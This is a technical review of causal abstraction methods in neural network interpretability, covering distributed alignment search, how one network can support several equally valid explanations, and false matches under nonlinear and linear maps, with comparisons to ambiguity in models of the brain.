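The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Suppose a researcher thinks h₁ stores p and h₂ stores q. With a base of p = 0, q = 1 and a source of p = 1, q = 1, swapping in the source's p should change the answer to "true". But replacing h₁ with its source value of 0.60 gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

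The network does store p and q separately, but along rotated axes. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back gives one coordinate equal to p and another equal to q. Swapping the p coordinate between two inputs gives the right answer for every pair.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes it as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. The researcher chooses a simple model, a layer, and the number of coordinates that each variable should occupy. The search then repeats the following steps while the network's own weights stay fixed:

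1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations with the current rotation.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back, insert it into the network and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly, so that the output moves towards the one the simple model predicts.

A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

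Geiger and Wu's team applied DAS to a network trained to determine whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. They found coordinates for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with an IIA of 100%. They could not break these variables down into representations of the individual objects, which suggests that the network computes the two comparisons as intermediate steps.

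A second experiment also reached 100%. A language model judged whether one sentence followed from another when the two differed by a single word, and the proposed variable was whether one word entailed the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Geiger and colleagues found that the coordinates for this variable split into one part for each word. The perfect score therefore did not show that the network computed the relation at that point, because the network was storing the two words separately and a later step could work out the relation from them.

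### Two descriptions of one layer

The same problem arises in the sum. Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, and the output is h₁ + h₂. The model that computes a + b first gets an IIA of 100%. In a rival model, this layer already contains the total a + b + c, and the rest of the network just copies it. Rotating the two units by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to h₁ + h₂ and another proportional to h₁ − h₂. For the base (1, 2, 3), the units are 3 and 3, and for the source (4, 5, 6), they are 9 and 6. Replacing only the base's sum coordinate with the source's changes the units to 7.5 and 7.5, so the output is 15, the source's total. This swap gives the source's total for every pair of inputs, as the rival model predicts, so the rival also gets an IIA of 100%.

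In one model the network has finished adding by this layer, and in the other it has not, yet each model passes all of its own tests. Testing more inputs would not help. Requiring each variable to occupy a single unit would rule out the rival model, but it would also rule out the correct account of the network that stores p and q at an angle.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted how often such conflicts arise. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively and kept the question the same, so different answers could not be due to different aims. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

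They tried the two usual research strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour when run alone, then interpret its units as logic gates. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

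As the width of the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one matching location and algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after about four gates.

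They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers alone, which have three units each, they found 3,209 circuits that performed this task. Searching the whole network was not feasible.

The circuit counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit passed if it was sufficient for the right answers, so the counts could include circuits that merely added unnecessary connections to another passing circuit. Different circuits also need not conflict. In the earlier max network, for example, either unit is enough, and the two circuits are consistent with each other. The counts for algorithms are harder to discount, because Méloux and colleagues kept only the smallest matches and required them to pass the intervention test.

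### Any algorithm, if the map is flexible enough

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires them. Any reversible function from activations to new coordinates would do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on this function, which they call the alignment map, a network that performs a task matches every algorithm for that task. The proof needs five assumptions:

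1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer, so the network never discards information about its input.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm a place.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

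They consider these assumptions reasonable for modern networks. Ignoring rounding, the second almost always holds in a transformer before training. The third could fail in principle but seems to hold in practice.

Roughly, the proof works because a swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no single input produces. The network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which activations correspond to that combination, so an unrestricted map can assign it activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. Such activations always exist by the third assumption.

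The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it. Sutter and Minder's team trained flexible nonlinear maps on the task of comparing two pairs. With rotations, the IIA of the expected algorithm fell substantially in the network's third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence about where the comparisons happen. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights.

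They then used the indirect-object task, in which a model must finish a sentence with the name that appears only once. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the two names appear. They tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size with an IIA of 100%.

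A model with random weights can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the procedure. The model provided activations that differed between sentences, and the map learned how to use them by training on the algorithm's answers. A powerful enough probe has the same weakness, since it can learn to compute a property that the network never computes. Rotations were much less prone to this problem. In the 410-million-parameter model, their score rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, which began to appear around step 3,000.

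### False matches with linear maps

Allowing only linear maps, the simple remedy these results suggest, is not enough to prevent false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, describes false matches that join two unrelated directions in a network's activations. The inputs differ along one direction, and the other controls the output.

For example, let g be −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, and let n be −1 for a singular verb and 1 for a plural one. The network uses n, but not g, to choose the verb. We can also describe the same activations with the coordinates n + g and g, which is a reversible linear change.

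| | n | g | n + g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Source: "the woman" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Base after swapping n + g | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Both subjects are singular, but after the swap n + g is 0 and g is still −1, so n must be 1 and the network produces a plural verb. It looks as if the network makes verbs plural for feminine subjects, but it doesn't. The misleading patches that Makelov and colleagues found also combined an irrelevant direction with an effective one, but there the effective direction was dormant on normal inputs. Here the network uses the effective direction all the time.

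Sutter and Yao's team found this match in the language model Pythia-1b, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Nobody would seriously propose such a rule, so they also tested a hypothesis that researchers had proposed, that a model adding two-digit numbers has a variable for carrying the one. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, a swap that removes the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. The team could find such a variable with the slightly more flexible maps but not with rotations.

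Two checks suggested that the match was false. Deleting the map's two directions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needs them. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that compensation by other parts could hide some of their importance. The direction that separated inputs with a carry from those without one was also perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. When they tested a real rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, the corresponding two directions were aligned. These checks do not show that the model lacks a carry variable, since it could store one in a nonlinear form.

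### What a good match requires

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) replies to the 2025 theorem by connecting it to an older dispute in philosophy. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, far too many systems implement far too many computations. Many philosophers answered that the mapping must also preserve cause-and-effect relations, but the 2025 theorem applies even to mappings that do.

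Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and are willing to leave that class unrestricted. Even with a contorted map, a researcher knows exactly how to change the activations to get the result the algorithm predicts, so someone who thinks explanation is only about control has no grounds to reject such a map. They add that a true claim of implementation may still explain very little, because researchers almost never want to understand only the inputs they have already examined.

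This makes generalisation the main test. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, they should be able to do the same with arrows pointing up and down as soon as they can tell the arrows apart. An explanation that matches behaviour only on the original shapes and faces doesn't support that prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle altered versions of a task, such as one in which prices appear in a different currency.

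Testing on held-out inputs is a good way to detect maps that memorise. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its score was low. The test is less reliable at detecting false matches with a simple form. The match between gender and verb number held up on held-out sentences. In the adding network, both accounts of the layer generalise to every possible input.

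Restricting the maps helps with different cases, but the right restriction depends on how networks store information. Linear maps are a reasonable default because later layers can easily read linearly stored information. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained language model stored nonlinearly, though researchers had found nonlinear storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences. A researcher who allows only linear maps would miss variables stored nonlinearly, but one who allows nonlinear maps has to show that the network, rather than the map, computes the variable.

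Another response is to give up the demand for a single explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. Similarly, one account of a network may be best for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. Méloux and colleagues also take this option seriously, comparing it to classical mechanics, whose two formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

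Pluralism is convincing for descriptions at different levels, such as one of single units and one of the numbers they represent. It doesn't resolve the conflicts in the XOR network, where the rival explanations are at the same level and serve the same purpose. If two of them predict different results for some new intervention, a researcher can run it and reject at least one. If they predict the same results for every intervention that anyone cares about, choosing between them has no practical consequence, but the question of what the network "really" computes remains unanswered.

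### Stating the assumptions

A high IIA supports an explanation only together with assumptions about the map and the search. In a position paper from May 2026, Lin and Liu list two for causal abstraction: that the match between activations and variables holds up under intervention, and that the search found real structure and not a statistical artefact. They want any interpretability paper that makes a causal claim to do five things:

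- say in the abstract that the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- test at least one of them, or say what evidence would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

They borrow the idea from econometrics, where such statements are routine although the disputes about them continue.

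Their audit of ten papers, which included a search of the main text, found that six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five used a test score to support a causal claim without separately explaining why the score would identify the cause, and three more did this in part. In a larger audit of 30 papers, 19 relied on test scores in this way by a strict count, including all three on causal abstraction, and 26 did by a looser count.

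The larger audit is weak evidence about what the papers contain. It found that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text. They also agreed on how much a paper disclosed in only 57% of cases. Lin and Liu present the audits as illustrations and rest their case on the logical point that a network can get a perfect score without performing the task at all. The random Pythia models support this point well.

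### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an algorithm, whatever it is. This is an easier problem than identifying the algorithm in one network. If a small model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers can study the small one instead.

On their definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they sample some. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. Then they check whether two variants of the same model have more similar activations than variants of different models, where similarity means how well a linear map turns one set into the other. Over n rounds with two comparisons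 each, they count the number s of comparisons in which the variants of the same model are at least as close, and calculate

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models share an algorithm, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s is close to n and the congruity is close to 1. If variants of the same model are always closer, s is 2n and the congruity is 0.

To test the measure, they wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted. They built 100 networks for each procedure. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between those with different sorting procedures, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. It therefore also reflected how closely related the procedures were.

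Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for the indirect-object task and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, though two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

The method doesn't require choosing a description of the algorithm, but part of the uniqueness problem remains. Sun and Toneva need to know which components lie outside the circuit before they can make variants, and for the indirect-object task they took the circuits from earlier studies. If many circuits in a model pass the same tests, the choice of circuit could affect the result.

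### Missing data and open descriptions

Models of the brain are also not unique, but usually for a different reason. In dynamic causal modelling, a recording may determine only the product of a coupling strength and an instrument's gain, not each one separately, because nobody has measured the underlying neural activity. Geiger and colleagues noted in 2021 that such difficulties do not arise in a trained network, because a researcher can observe and change every part of it. A trained network can still have several explanations, because more than one can meet the definition of a good explanation.

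| Unsettled question | Why it is open | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a brain signal is coupling and how much is gain? | The recording depends only on their product | Measuring the hidden activity |
| Does one region drive another, or does a third drive both? | Passive recordings can be identical | Stimulating the first region |
| Which circuit computes XOR in a small network? | Several circuits are each sufficient | Deciding whether a circuit must also be necessary |
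| Does a layer hold a + b or the total? | Each account passes its own interchange tests | Deciding which maps to allow |

Better instruments would answer the first two questions, but the last two require deciding what counts as an explanation, which brain researchers would have to do even with perfect instruments. Geiger and colleagues begin their 2025 paper by imagining unlimited access to every neuron, and argue that much of the work of explaining thought would remain. Part of the ambiguity in brain models is already of this type. For example, a description in terms of two hidden populations and one in terms of their sum and difference fit the same dynamics equally well until a researcher specifies which quantities count as the parts.

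Full access lets researchers find out how serious the problem is. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in a small network and check each one, whereas nobody can count the models that would fit a brain recording equally well. An exhaustive search is infeasible for a large language model, so a researcher who has found one good match usually doesn't know how many others exist.
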